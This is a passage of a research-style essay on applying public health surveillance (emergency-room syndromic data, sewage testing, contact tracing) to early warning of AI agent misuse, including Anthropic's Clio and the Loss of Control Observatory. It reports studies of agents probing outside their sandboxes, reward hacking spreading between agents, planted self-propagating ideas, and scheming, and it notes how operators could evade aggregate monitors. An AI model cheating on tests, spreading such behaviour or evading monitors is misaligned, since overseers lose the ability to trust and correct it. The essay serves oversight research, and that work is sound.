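# Public health surveillance as a model for AI early warning: from anonymous group signals to identifying individuals

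## How public health moves from anonymous signals to named people

Public health surveillance is the routine collection and analysis of health data by officials who can act on it. Some of the data identify patients by name, as when a doctor reports a measles case to the health department. Other data describe only groups, such as how many people came to a city's emergency rooms with a fever last night, or whether its sewage contains poliovirus. Health departments use the group data to notice a possible problem, and the named records to find out who is ill and who may get sick next.

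Here, the aggregate stage is the part of public health surveillance in which analysts see only group counts or summaries, and the identification stage is the part in which investigators single out a particular person. An alarm is supposed to connect the two stages. It is a judgement, made by a statistical test or a person, that a group signal is higher than expected. The same arrangement might work for monitoring AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with limited human direction, but that depends a good deal on how it works in practice in public health.

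### Counting symptoms

Syndromic surveillance means monitoring counts of symptoms, or of related behaviour such as shopping, before any diagnosis is confirmed. American interest in it grew after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, when officials wanted to detect a biological attack sooner than doctors' reports would allow. Getsova and Rangelova (2026) point out in their review, *Syndromic Surveillance*, that reports doctors choose to submit may leave out mild or unusual cases, and so hide the true start of an outbreak. An automatic count of every patient who arrives does not depend on what doctors choose to report. In some studies, sales of diarrhoea remedies rose about two weeks before doctors confirmed an outbreak, though a Japanese study found little benefit in monitoring pharmacies for influenza.

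The largest American example is the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with state and local health departments. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, staff enter the complaint, symptoms and diagnosis codes in the hospital's electronic record as usual. According to CDC's *NSSP and Health Care Providers*, the hospital then sends a "de-identified" version to the health department, or to an exchange that pools records from many hospitals. The department or exchange passes it to a shared database called the BioSense Platform, where analysts can break down the visits by age, sex or place and set alerts for particular kinds of visit. Most records arrive within 24 hours of the visit. CDC's *About NSSP* reports that more than 7,500 facilities, including 85% of US emergency departments, take part and together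 send over 10.2 million messages a day.

An AI version would need something like BioSense's privacy arrangements. According to HHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2023), the federal health department's review of BioSense, hospitals and health departments may not send a patient's name, address, complete date of birth or identifying numbers. CDC scans the data for these every week, deletes any record that contains them, and blocks the facility that sent it until the sender has fixed the fault. The remaining records are still fairly detailed. They contain the facility, the time of the visit, the month and year of birth, gender, race, symptoms and free-text medical notes.

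Analysts also need to know which messages belong together, since one visit can produce several. Before sending the data, the contributing agency turns the hospital's medical record number and the patient's month and year of birth into a unique code, which it puts on every message about that visit. The record number itself never reaches BioSense. An analyst at CDC can therefore see that two messages concern the same patient, but would have to ask the sender who the patient is. A record that connects an anonymous entry to a person is called a linkage key, and in the NSSP the people who watch for outbreaks do not hold it.

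They also do not all see the same data. A participating health department can see its own records and those of jurisdictions it has a sharing agreement with. Administrators and developers who maintain the platform may come across personal details while working on it. States add their own rules. For example, the Virginia Department of Health's *BioSense Platform Virginia User Confidentiality Policy* (2017) restricts access to people who need it to do their jobs.

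### Testing sewage

Wastewater surveillance means testing pooled sewage for traces of infection or chemicals in the population the sewer serves. Infected people shed viruses and bacteria into toilets, showers and washing machines. Workers at the treatment plant take a sample of untreated sewage, and a laboratory tests it. In the United States, results can be ready five to seven days after the waste enters the sewer, according to CDC. That is slower than an emergency-room feed, but it counts people even if they don't feel ill, find a doctor or take a test. The samples are collected without names, and the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026) calls the method "non-intrusive and anonymous", which is a fair description for a large city.

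The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) runs England's current programme, PRISM (Pathogen Risk Intelligence through Surveillance and Modelling). Its network covers the wastewater of around 25 million people, according to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026). PRISM's laboratories test each sample for many targets, including norovirus, influenza, RSV and COVID-19, whereas earlier government testing tended to look for one at a time. For now, the results mostly show whether a pathogen is present, not whether it is increasing. The team is also trying methods that can detect organisms nobody thought to look for.

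PRISM grew out of a polio programme, and polio is the best-documented English case of sewage testing raising an alarm. UKHSA's *Environmental surveillance for polio* reports that, as of April 2025, the programme took monthly samples from 28 treatment works, chosen for low vaccination rates nearby or a higher risk of imported virus. A positive sample is often harmless, and one-off findings need no action. Some countries use an oral vaccine that contains live, weakened virus, which recently vaccinated travellers shed for a short time. To tell a traveller from an outbreak, the laboratory sequences the gene for one of the virus's surface proteins and measures how far it has mutated from the vaccine strain. A small difference suggests a recent vaccination, while a larger one means the virus has been reproducing for longer, in one person or several.

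In 2022, poliovirus turned up repeatedly in London sewage. UKHSA's *Identification of poliovirus type 2 PV2 in London sewage* (2022) reported virus in February and April samples from the Beckton works, which serves close to 4 million people in north and east London. The February virus differed from the vaccine strain by a single mutation in the gene. By August, the same strain had been detected over a period of more than 60 days, long enough for officials to declare it was circulating. They expanded sampling to more sites, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended a booster dose for every child in London aged one to nine. The last related detection was that November.

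That booster campaign was offered to an age group across a whole city and did not depend on finding the people who were shedding the virus. When a remedy is cheap, safe and useful to everyone in a group, officials can respond to an alarm without identifying individuals. AI misuse may have similar remedies (a provider could tighten a safeguard for all its users at once), and they are worth considering before anyone tries to identify individual users.

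### Finding the people

When the remedy has to reach particular people, health departments use case investigation and contact tracing. Case investigators confirm that someone has the disease and learn how they caught it and whom they may have exposed. Contact tracers then identify, monitor and support the exposed people. The World Health Organization says its 2025 guideline on contact tracing applies only "once cases have been identified", so a suspicious count alone is not enough.

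Investigators begin by confirming the case. For measles, *Chapter 7* of CDC's surveillance manual requires a laboratory result or a direct link to a patient who has one. Without either, a patient with a fever, the typical rash and other symptoms is only a "probable" case. The standard is strict because people report many other rashes as measles once an outbreak is in the news, and counting them all would inflate a health department's figures.

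The next step is to interview the patient. *Steps for COVID 19 Case Investigation*, from ASTHO, the association of US state health officials, called for the patient to be told the result, preferably within 24 hours of the first report. The investigator then explained how to isolate, asked what help the patient needed to do so, and asked for the names of close contacts. CDC's *Contact Tracing*, a page from 2020, defined a close contact as anyone who had been within six feet of the patient for a total of 15 minutes, starting two days before the first symptoms. The period differs for other diseases. A measles patient, for example, is infectious from four days before the rash until four days after it.

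The health department then tells the contacts that they have been exposed, follows up with them, and asks them to take a test, stay at home or both, depending on the disease. It does not tell them who exposed them. CDC's rule was that staff did not discuss the patient's identity "even if asked". The investigator now has a name, a medical result and a list of people the patient has recently been near. This is far more than the emergency-room record contained, so fewer people are allowed to see it.

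WHO conditionally recommends searching intensively for contacts, following them up actively and adding tests, but it rates the evidence for all three as very low certainty. The results for measles are more encouraging. Of 3,873 US cases between 2001 and 2019, CDC lists only 158, or 4%, with an unknown source. For the rest, investigators found a link to an imported case or genetic evidence of an imported virus. But measles is rare in the United States and easy to recognise, and laboratories can compare viruses from different patients. Investigators of AI misuse may have none of these advantages.

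### The order in practice

The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) illustrates how these steps fit together with a hypothetical case in which SARS, the severe respiratory disease of 2002–03, reappears in south-eastern China. US airports start testing the lavatory waste of direct flights from the region, and one flight's sample comes back positive. Epidemiologists obtain the passenger list, contact everyone on it, ask for voluntary samples and advise 14 days of quarantine. Two adults who were travelling together test positive, so investigators have identified them without waiting for either to reach a hospital.

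The example is hypothetical, however, and the National Academies offer it as a contrast to "the traditional approach", in which tracing starts after somebody has been hospitalised. Plenty of outbreaks come to light that way round. Physicians in Wuhan reported the cluster of unexplained pneumonia that turned out to be COVID-19. Scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant in November 2021, and their report prompted American laboratories to start testing wastewater for it specifically. In that case the knowledge ran backwards: someone had to find and describe the thing before the group monitoring could look for it. Getsova and Rangelova report that across many studies syndromic data flagged outbreaks two to fourteen days before standard laboratory reports, but they too call the overall evidence mixed. So a system that watches only group counts, and has no way to take a report from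 an alert doctor, would miss a good deal. (How often such systems raise the alarm over nothing is a separate trouble, and a large one.)

The term "de-identified" can also mislead. HHS says that individuals cannot be identified by the BioSense system. The Network for Public Health Law's *Syndromic Surveillance* (2025) warns that data of this kind are unlikely to meet the definition of de-identification in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that a risk of re-identification remains. VDH goes further and classes the same kind of data as protected health information. These positions can be reconciled. BioSense contains no names or record numbers, so nobody can look a patient up directly, but the details it does contain can identify someone in combination. If a small rural hospital records a visit at 4 a.m. on a Sunday by a woman born in March 1931 who fell from a tractor, many local people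 could name her.

The designers can't just delete the notes either. HHS calls them "the life blood of syndromic surveillance" because analysts can search them for something that no existing category covers. The notes are therefore the most useful field for catching a new threat and the most likely to reveal who a patient is. Anyone summarising what people ask of AI systems should expect the same difficulty, because the revealing part is also free text.

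Sewage surveillance has a similar problem, because sampling a smaller group improves detection but makes its members less anonymous. A sample from four million people is anonymous. A sample from one plane is much less so, since anyone with the passenger list can work through the names. At a large treatment works, as the National Academies explain, a negative result may only mean that the virus is too dilute to find. In one early study, by contrast, six of eight aircraft tested positive for the COVID-19 virus when each flight had a single known case. UKHSA plans to explore sampling at hospitals and transport hubs, which would also mean testing smaller groups.

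### The proposal for AI

The proposal for AI uses the same two stages. Most people who use a powerful AI agent reach it through a provider, the company that runs the model. The provider gives each customer an account and logs what the account asked for and what the agent did in response. Analysts would first watch group-level traces of this activity with the account details removed, such as the number of agents that probe the control systems of power stations each day. No one would identify a particular agent or its operator (the person or organisation that set it to work) unless there had been an alarm and the law allowed it.

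Monitoring in two stages is attractive because nearly everybody would stay anonymous, counted only as part of a group. The obvious alternative is to give every agent a traceable identity. A universal register would help trace an agent afterwards, but people who worry about catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, want to know while there is still time to intervene. The register would also create a permanent record of what millions of people do with AI for ordinary reasons in order to catch a handful, who would have the strongest motive to register under a stolen name.

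The analogy with public health is weaker in some places than in others. Sewage samples reach the laboratory without names, but an AI provider's logs are tied to accounts from the start. Anonymity in the aggregate stage would therefore depend on rules and engineering that control who may see which fields and who holds the linkage key. This makes the emergency-room system a closer model than sewage testing. Identifying an account also may not identify the person responsible, since one customer may run a thousand agents and a thief may be running someone else's. The operator of an agent built to attack a power station has strong reason to lie to investigators, whereas a measles patient generally wants to get better and has little reason to lie.

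Does the design still work when it is applied to software instead of patients? If it does, what kind of alarm should be enough to justify opening a provider's records and identifying the account holder? And how much of the design still works when the target, human or machine, knows about the monitoring and tries to hide from it?

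## Which AI hazards show up in group data before the harm is done

Health departments do not test sewage for every disease, because for some, such as Zika, it would give no useful warning. The National Academies describe a model in which more than one person in a thousand would have to be shedding the virus before the most sensitive test had even a 50% chance of finding it. Testing at that sensitivity would not help a city catch its first few cases.

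An AI provider has to make the same kind of choice before it counts anything. A hazard suits the two-stage design if it meets four conditions:

1. Many small events come before the large one.
2. The small events leave a trace that somebody can measure.
3. The alarm comes early enough to leave time to act.
4. Somebody can take an action that would help.

Polio, for which there is a vaccine, meets all of them. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance*, a study of the 2022 outbreak in New York State, assumes one case of paralysis for every 2,000 infections among unvaccinated people. By the time one person is paralysed, many others have probably carried the virus and shed it into the sewers. The New York outbreak came to light when a young adult went to hospital with paralysis. No other case of paralysis had appeared by October 2024, although laboratories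 found the virus in the wastewater of several communities.

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) looked for early signs of this kind in AI agents. They followed 200 agents through the same 18 tasks, much as medical researchers follow a group of nurses for years to see who falls ill. Each task came with a folder that included files the agent did not need. In 23% of tasks the agent opened one anyway, which they call curiosity. In 18% it "probed", for example by searching outside its folder or trying something the system blocked. After adjusting for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, they found that the odds of probing were 1.96 times higher when the agent had already been curious during that task.

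This is a precursor, but perhaps a weak one, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.08 to 3.55 and the real effect could be close to nothing. A precursor is worth counting only if it rises and falls with the behaviour it is meant to predict, but curiosity fell with experience, from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Analysts who counted only the unneeded files would have seen a reassuring decline while probing continued as before.

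A hazard often leaves only a faint trace in group data. *Detecting Mpox Cases Through Wastewater Surveillance* compared sewage tests with known mpox cases in US counties. The tests had a 13.8% chance of detecting the virus on a day when at least one person was shedding it, and a 48.3% chance when 15 or more people were. An AI provider has better data, because its logs can record every command an agent runs. But if an operator downloads a model and runs it on private computers, no provider has a log of what it does.

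*Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System*, which covers 281 US counties, estimates that COVID-19 sewage data gives four to six days' warning of outbreaks, as defined by case counts. Public reports of AI incidents arrive much more slowly. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving car incidents in a database that relies on media reports. They also warn that a rise in reports may only mean that more cars are on the road or that journalists have become more interested. A provider would therefore have to use its own logs for early warning.

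The need for an available action is easy to forget when the data are interesting. The National Academies advise officials to decide what they will do about a positive result before they design the sampling. For example, the Academies would test the waste of individual planes only if there were a clear threat and a defined response.

### A faulty release

When a food company ships a contaminated batch, people who have never met fall ill at about the same time. A faulty model release could have a similar effect. Suppose a provider updates its model on Monday, and by Tuesday agents at thousands of unrelated companies are deleting files they should have kept. Jiang and Colditz compare an agent's underlying model to its genes, and millions of agents may run on the same model from a popular provider.

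This common-source pattern fits the method best. Each deletion is a small event, and most of the harm comes from the total. The count of deletions jumps when the update is released. The provider can fix the problem by restoring the old version, without identifying any customers. If the provider first releases the update to a small share of users, it has more time to act and can compare them with everyone still on the old version.

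The exception is a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. If the new model misbehaves only when it interacts with one type of industrial control software, there may be no minor accidents before the serious one.

### Spread between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, reading each other's messages and building on each other's code, so a bad habit might spread between them like an infection. The most direct evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. The experiments included 20,111 agents, with each working session counted as an agent and counted again in each round. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it.

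Every agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Agents were instructed not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported the fault, while a cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

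Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by the system. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

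Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, the closest thing to an outbreak. Each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and nothing carried an "accepted" label. In the networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. A provider that counted programs written to suit a test would have seen the rise while most agents were still following the rules.

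It is harder to say how much of the rise was contagion. In the smaller experiments Vaid changed one thing at a time, such as the label on a cheat, so they are good evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. But in the networks Vaid chose only the planted agent's neighbours. After that, agents with cheating neighbours may have differed from the rest in other ways, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Seeing honest teammates fail can be enough to make an agent cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, while none did after seeing an empty file.

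Some of the cheating had a common source. In the first live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the opening round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the shared instructions saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents given an empty file and no such sentence. Cheating caused by shared instructions and cheating spread by copying could look much the same on a provider's chart, but the provider would fix the first by deleting a sentence and the second by stopping agents from copying each other.

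The habit also disappeared when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It carried over better within a single conversation. Agents whose first problem came with an accepted cheat cheated on the next one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

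Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating. The results therefore show that many current agents will copy a forbidden shortcut that solves a problem they share. We do not know how often a first cheat appears among agents in ordinary use, or whether they would copy something more dangerous that did not help with their work.

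A message designed to spread may last longer. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents persuade each other to adopt. When they planted an idea in one agent's standing instructions, the agent passed it on in ordinary messages. Agents also wrote the idea into files, where it survived a reset that cleared their working memory.

An agent may carry such an idea for some time before it does anything harmful. Jeff Kaufman, who co-leads the Nucleic Acid Observatory at the biosecurity group SecureBio, calls the medical equivalent a "stealth" pandemic. Something like a faster-spreading HIV could infect a very large share of the population before doctors noticed a cluster of unusual symptoms. Sewage testing could find it sooner because it looks for the virus itself. Similarly, analysts of AI agents would do better to count copies of the suspicious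 text or code than to wait for harmful acts.

Warning the agents is also a remedy, and it does not require identifying anyone. The planted ideas failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But the warning has to come early. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the system had not yet ruled on a cheat, compared with 82% once it had accepted the cheat.

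### Many accounts under one operator

One operator may open hundreds of accounts to send spam, try stolen passwords or get round a limit on use. Each account can look ordinary while the total does not, so group data have an advantage over checking accounts one by one. (Anthropic has found coordinated abuse in this way with Clio, a tool that summarises large numbers of conversations.)

These schemes often depend on volume, so many small events come before most of the harm. A fraudster may need thousands of attempts to find a few victims. A scheme leaves a weaker trace if its operator splits it into pieces that each look innocent, because analysts then have to recognise that the pieces belong together.

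A small campaign can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance* reports a simulation that began with about 100 people shedding the virus. A reliable signal required at least a fourfold increase in that number and two series of six consecutive samples, mainly because some people shed much more virus than others. AI use also varies widely between accounts, since one customer may ask a question a week and another may run agents all night.

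Unlike a virus, an operator can also choose how fast to expand. Adding accounts slowly may keep the count below the alarm threshold, while starting them all at once leaves little time to respond. The main remedy is to close the accounts, which the provider must first find. Of the patterns that group data can reveal, this one therefore has the strongest case for an identification stage.

### A single concealed act

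Group data can't give early warning of a harm that no smaller events precede. One person might open a single account, ask an agent for help with one step in making a pathogen, present it as routine laboratory work and never come back. Or an agent might break into a power station's control system at its first attempt. In either case, by the time the group count goes from zero to one, the agent has already given the help or broken in.

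Better measurement would not fix this. In March, SecureBio (2026) reported that a sewage network it belongs to had found a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, though it adds that judging the test's sensitivity would require knowing how many cases the test had missed. But the laboratory knew what measles looks like and expected to find none. The finding was also useful because one measles case can lead to more, which health officials still have time to prevent, whereas a successful attack on a power station may leave nothing to prevent.

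A provider can instead check every request for signs of a dangerous project, and probably should, but that is a different method because it examines each user's activity from the start rather than waiting for a change in the group. Group data could help if the attacker rehearsed, or if many other people tried the same thing and failed first. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason not to rehearse where a provider can see. This gap matters because preventing a single catastrophic act is a large part of what people hope an early-warning system would do.

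### How much time an alarm leaves

For a hazard that spreads, a short calculation shows how quickly somebody has to respond. Let N be the number of agents and p the fraction affected when the alarm goes off. Let L be the lag between the alarm and an effective response, and d the time it takes for the number affected to double. When the response takes effect, the number affected is about

pN × 2^(L/d)

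up to a maximum of N. With 10 million agents and an alarm at 1 in 10,000, the problem has reached 1,000 agents when the alarm goes off. If the response takes three days, the results are as follows.

| Doubling time | Agents affected after three days |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 2,000 |
| 1 day | 8,000 |
| 12 hours | 64,000 |
| 6 hours | 4.1 million |
| 1 hour | All 10 million, after about 13 hours |

The formula overstates the bottom two rows, because growth slows as fewer unaffected agents remain. A standard correction reduces 4.1 million to about 2.9 million. With it, hourly doubling takes about a day to reach nearly every agent, so three days would still be much too long.

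It is unclear which row is realistic. In Vaid's networks, cheating doubled about every two rounds, and each round was one attempt at a programming problem. If an attempt took ten minutes, cheating would double about every 20 minutes. But those agents all read their neighbours' code, whereas most agents in ordinary use probably have little contact with each other, so a real outbreak could spread much more slowly or die out.

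Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived a similar formula for the size of a disease outbreak when the alarm is raised. They divide the number of cases a system must detect before it raises the alarm by the chance of detecting each case. They then multiply by the number of people each case infects, once for every generation of infections during the delay. Doubling the chance of detection halves the size of the outbreak at the alarm, but each further generation of delay multiplies it again.

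Doctors in Wuhan identified COVID-19 after about 3,400 cases. In the model, routine testing of hospital patients would have found it after about 2,300, less than half a week sooner. Sewage testing would have found it only after about 4,600, partly because each simulated treatment plant served 650,000 people. For HIV, however, hospital monitoring could have raised the alarm an estimated 110 weeks earlier. Extra monitoring is most valuable for hazards that people are slow to notice by themselves. An AI provider whose customers complain within an hour of a bad update may gain little from it.

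### Comparison with a new virus

An alarm at 1 in 10,000 is ambitious by public health standards. Laboratories look for viruses that nobody has described by using metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* describes a system that searches these fragments for places where the genome of a known virus is joined to an unfamiliar sequence. In its simulation of a virus shed like the one that causes COVID-19, with about $1.5 million a year of sequencing, the median alarm came when 0.2% of the local population, or 1 in 500, was infected. The 90th percentile was 0.5%.

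Kaufman has since estimated that a system able to detect a new pathogen before it infects 1 in 1,000 people would cost around $10 million a year. Making it ten times as sensitive would require about ten times as much sequencing. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues used data from three earlier studies to estimate the yearly cost of detection at the 1-in-10,000 level at a single site. Their estimates were about $2 million, $7.9 million and more than $1 billion. Adding a step that concentrates chosen viruses cut the two lower figures to about $69,000 and $287,000, but the step works only for those viruses and may make the test worse at finding unexpected ones.

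Coverage is also still small. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 27 sites serving 13 million people.

The process has also been slow. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's estimate allowed five days from start to finish. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, it has actually taken fourteen, and the OpenAI Foundation has granted the group $17.2 million to help reduce that to three. Infections with the original strain of COVID-19 doubled about every three days, the figure SecureBio uses in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*. At that rate, infections multiply about 25 times in fourteen days but only double in three.

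A provider doesn't have to transport samples to a laboratory, so it could update its counts every minute. It might well notice a problem in fewer than 1 in 10,000 agents if it knew what to look for. But greater sensitivity gives less extra warning when a hazard grows faster. Raising the alarm at a tenth of the previous level means raising it a little over three doublings earlier, which is ten days for the original COVID-19 and about three hours and twenty minutes for something that doubles hourly.

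The provider would need to decide in advance how to respond to spread that fast and let software begin the response, perhaps by stopping agents from reading shared files until someone has looked at the alarm. Identifying the account where the trouble began would probably take too long to help contain it, but might help prevent the next outbreak.

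## Choosing group signals of AI activity

A health department can track influenza through pharmacy sales, emergency visits, laboratory results or deaths. Each signal arrives at a different time and misses different patients. Anyone who wants early warning of trouble with AI agents has a similar choice among six main signals.

| Signal | What it counts | Who holds it | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
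| Automatic safety flags | Requests that match a known type of misuse | The provider | Almost none | Anything nobody has defined |
| Summaries of conversations | Conversations on similar subjects | The provider | Depends on how often the provider runs the analysis | Single cases, and customers the provider leaves out |
| Transcripts that users post | Incidents that a user notices and publishes | Anyone who collects them | Minutes to collect, weeks to publish a monthly count | Deliberate misuse and successful deception |
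| News databases | Events that journalists cover | The public | A day to several months | Minor or technical incidents |
| Compulsory reports | Events that a law defines | A regulator | Ten days for self-driving collisions in California | Anything outside the definition |
| A fixed group of agents | Behaviour per task | Researchers | Almost none once the tasks are done | Ordinary use and misuse |

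The provider's records are the fastest and most complete of these signals, but outsiders see only what the company decides to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of its systems misbehaving and announced plans for a disclosure framework (Kobie, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Later that month, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. Many of those episodes may turn out to be harmless, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the public had only a handful of cases from which to judge the problem.

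### Summarising what people ask for

The best-documented signal from a provider is Clio, which Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, described in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, tried to get round the privacy problem of free text by having AI models read the conversations, so that human analysts would see only summaries of large groups. The software works in five steps:

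1. **Extract features.** For each conversation it records features such as the language, the number of turns and the topic. It counts the turns directly and asks a model to describe the topic without any private details.
2. **Cluster.** It turns each topic description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups by assigning each one to the nearest group centre.
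3. **Remove small clusters.** It discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Describe.** A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private details.
5. **Audit.** A model reads the summaries and removes every cluster that still contains private information.

The software then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something as narrow as help with a dark comedy. Analysts can also colour the clusters by how fast they are growing, the most important feature for early warning.

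To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations probably change subject more often than artificial ones, so Clio may be less accurate on them.

Clio's developers tested its privacy protections by measuring how much private information remained after each step in an analysis of 5,000 real conversations. They found none in the final clusters, even though they counted details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private. But their main study covered a million conversations, and a test of 5,000 could have missed a rare leak. Clio also offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. One well-known guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data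 can change a published result, but it is difficult to apply to summaries written in ordinary language.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the method on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a provider could analyse a million conversations a day for about $180,000 a year, much less than the $1.5 million a year that sewage sequencing cost in the Nucleic Acid Observatory's simulation.

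Removing small clusters protects privacy but delays the alarm, because every outbreak starts small. Suppose a cluster must include at least 20 accounts. A hazard present in 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about 10 times in a run of 100,000, so the software would discard it. In a run of a million it would appear about 100 times, which would be enough if the conversations came from at least 20 accounts and the algorithm grouped them. The algorithm might not group them, since Tamkin and colleagues warn that the clustering can handle rare topics badly. A provider can therefore recover some, but not all, of the lost sensitivity by analysing more conversations.

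### Clio with the privacy steps switched off

Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the size thresholds and the privacy audit, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic does this so that it can identify users who are breaking its rules and act against them. Only a small number of authorised staff have access. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes the same arrangement, with one version of Clio for research and another, linkable to accounts, for safety.

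Anthropic's system is the best known for monitoring AI use anonymously, but it is not anonymous when it is used for safety, which is the purpose that matters here. Staff still start from a group pattern and look at individual accounts afterwards. But only a rule about who may see the data protects users, because Anthropic holds both the summaries and the accounts. CDC's analysts, by contrast, have to ask another agency for a patient's name.

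The three cases of abuse that Tamkin and colleagues describe suggest that giving up anonymity at the first stage was often unnecessary. In the first case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. In the second, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Both clusters were large and included many accounts, so they would probably have survived a size threshold. The third case was a group of "several accounts" with heavy traffic, whose owners were reselling access to Claude. A threshold on the number of accounts might well have hidden that group.

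A provider could therefore run the private version every day and use the linked version only for a cluster that had raised an alarm. The private version would miss some small groups, and an audit that removes the names of small businesses might delete a cluster of spam advertising such a business. It is not yet known how many real cases would be lost, but a provider could find out by running both versions on the same data.

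Anthropic has also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Of Clio's published uses, this is the closest to monitoring agents. Before the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations about American politics and Clio grouped them. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

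A provider's other signal is the automatic flag. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that flag conversations resembling known kinds of misuse. Like counting emergency visits by complaint, counting flags is quick but works only for categories that somebody has already defined. To check the flags, Tamkin and colleagues asked a model to rate a random sample of conversations for concern, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which is good, but the classifiers still made errors. They wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, questions about network programming, and combat statistics for creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, so a sudden rise in flags might reflect the popularity of a new fantasy game rather than more misuse. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

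Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, however serious its consequences, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Switching off the size threshold would keep the single case in the data, but somebody would still have to notice it among thousands of clusters. Group data have the same weakness when someone conceals a single act, and the linked version of Clio does not fix it.

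Clio's coverage of agents is also limited. The published research results exclude business customers, including all those who use the API, which lets other software call the model directly. Many agents run through the API. Anthropic's safety runs include some of this traffic, but they leave out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts stop Anthropic from keeping their data. Clio also analyses only conversations, not what happens in the world as a result. If an operator divides a project among several companies' models, each company will see only part of the pattern.

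### Transcripts that users post

Outsiders cannot run Clio on a company's logs, but users publish some of what their agents do. The Loss of Control Observatory collects these accounts from the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs it with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory mainly looks for scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. It also records behaviour that falls short of scheming but might lead to it, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

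*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the method worked between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers first searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation. They found 3,391,950 posts. An inexpensive AI model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed jokes, advertisements and general complaints, which left 183,420 posts, or about 5%. The paper calls these transcripts, although at this point they were only posts that might contain evidence.

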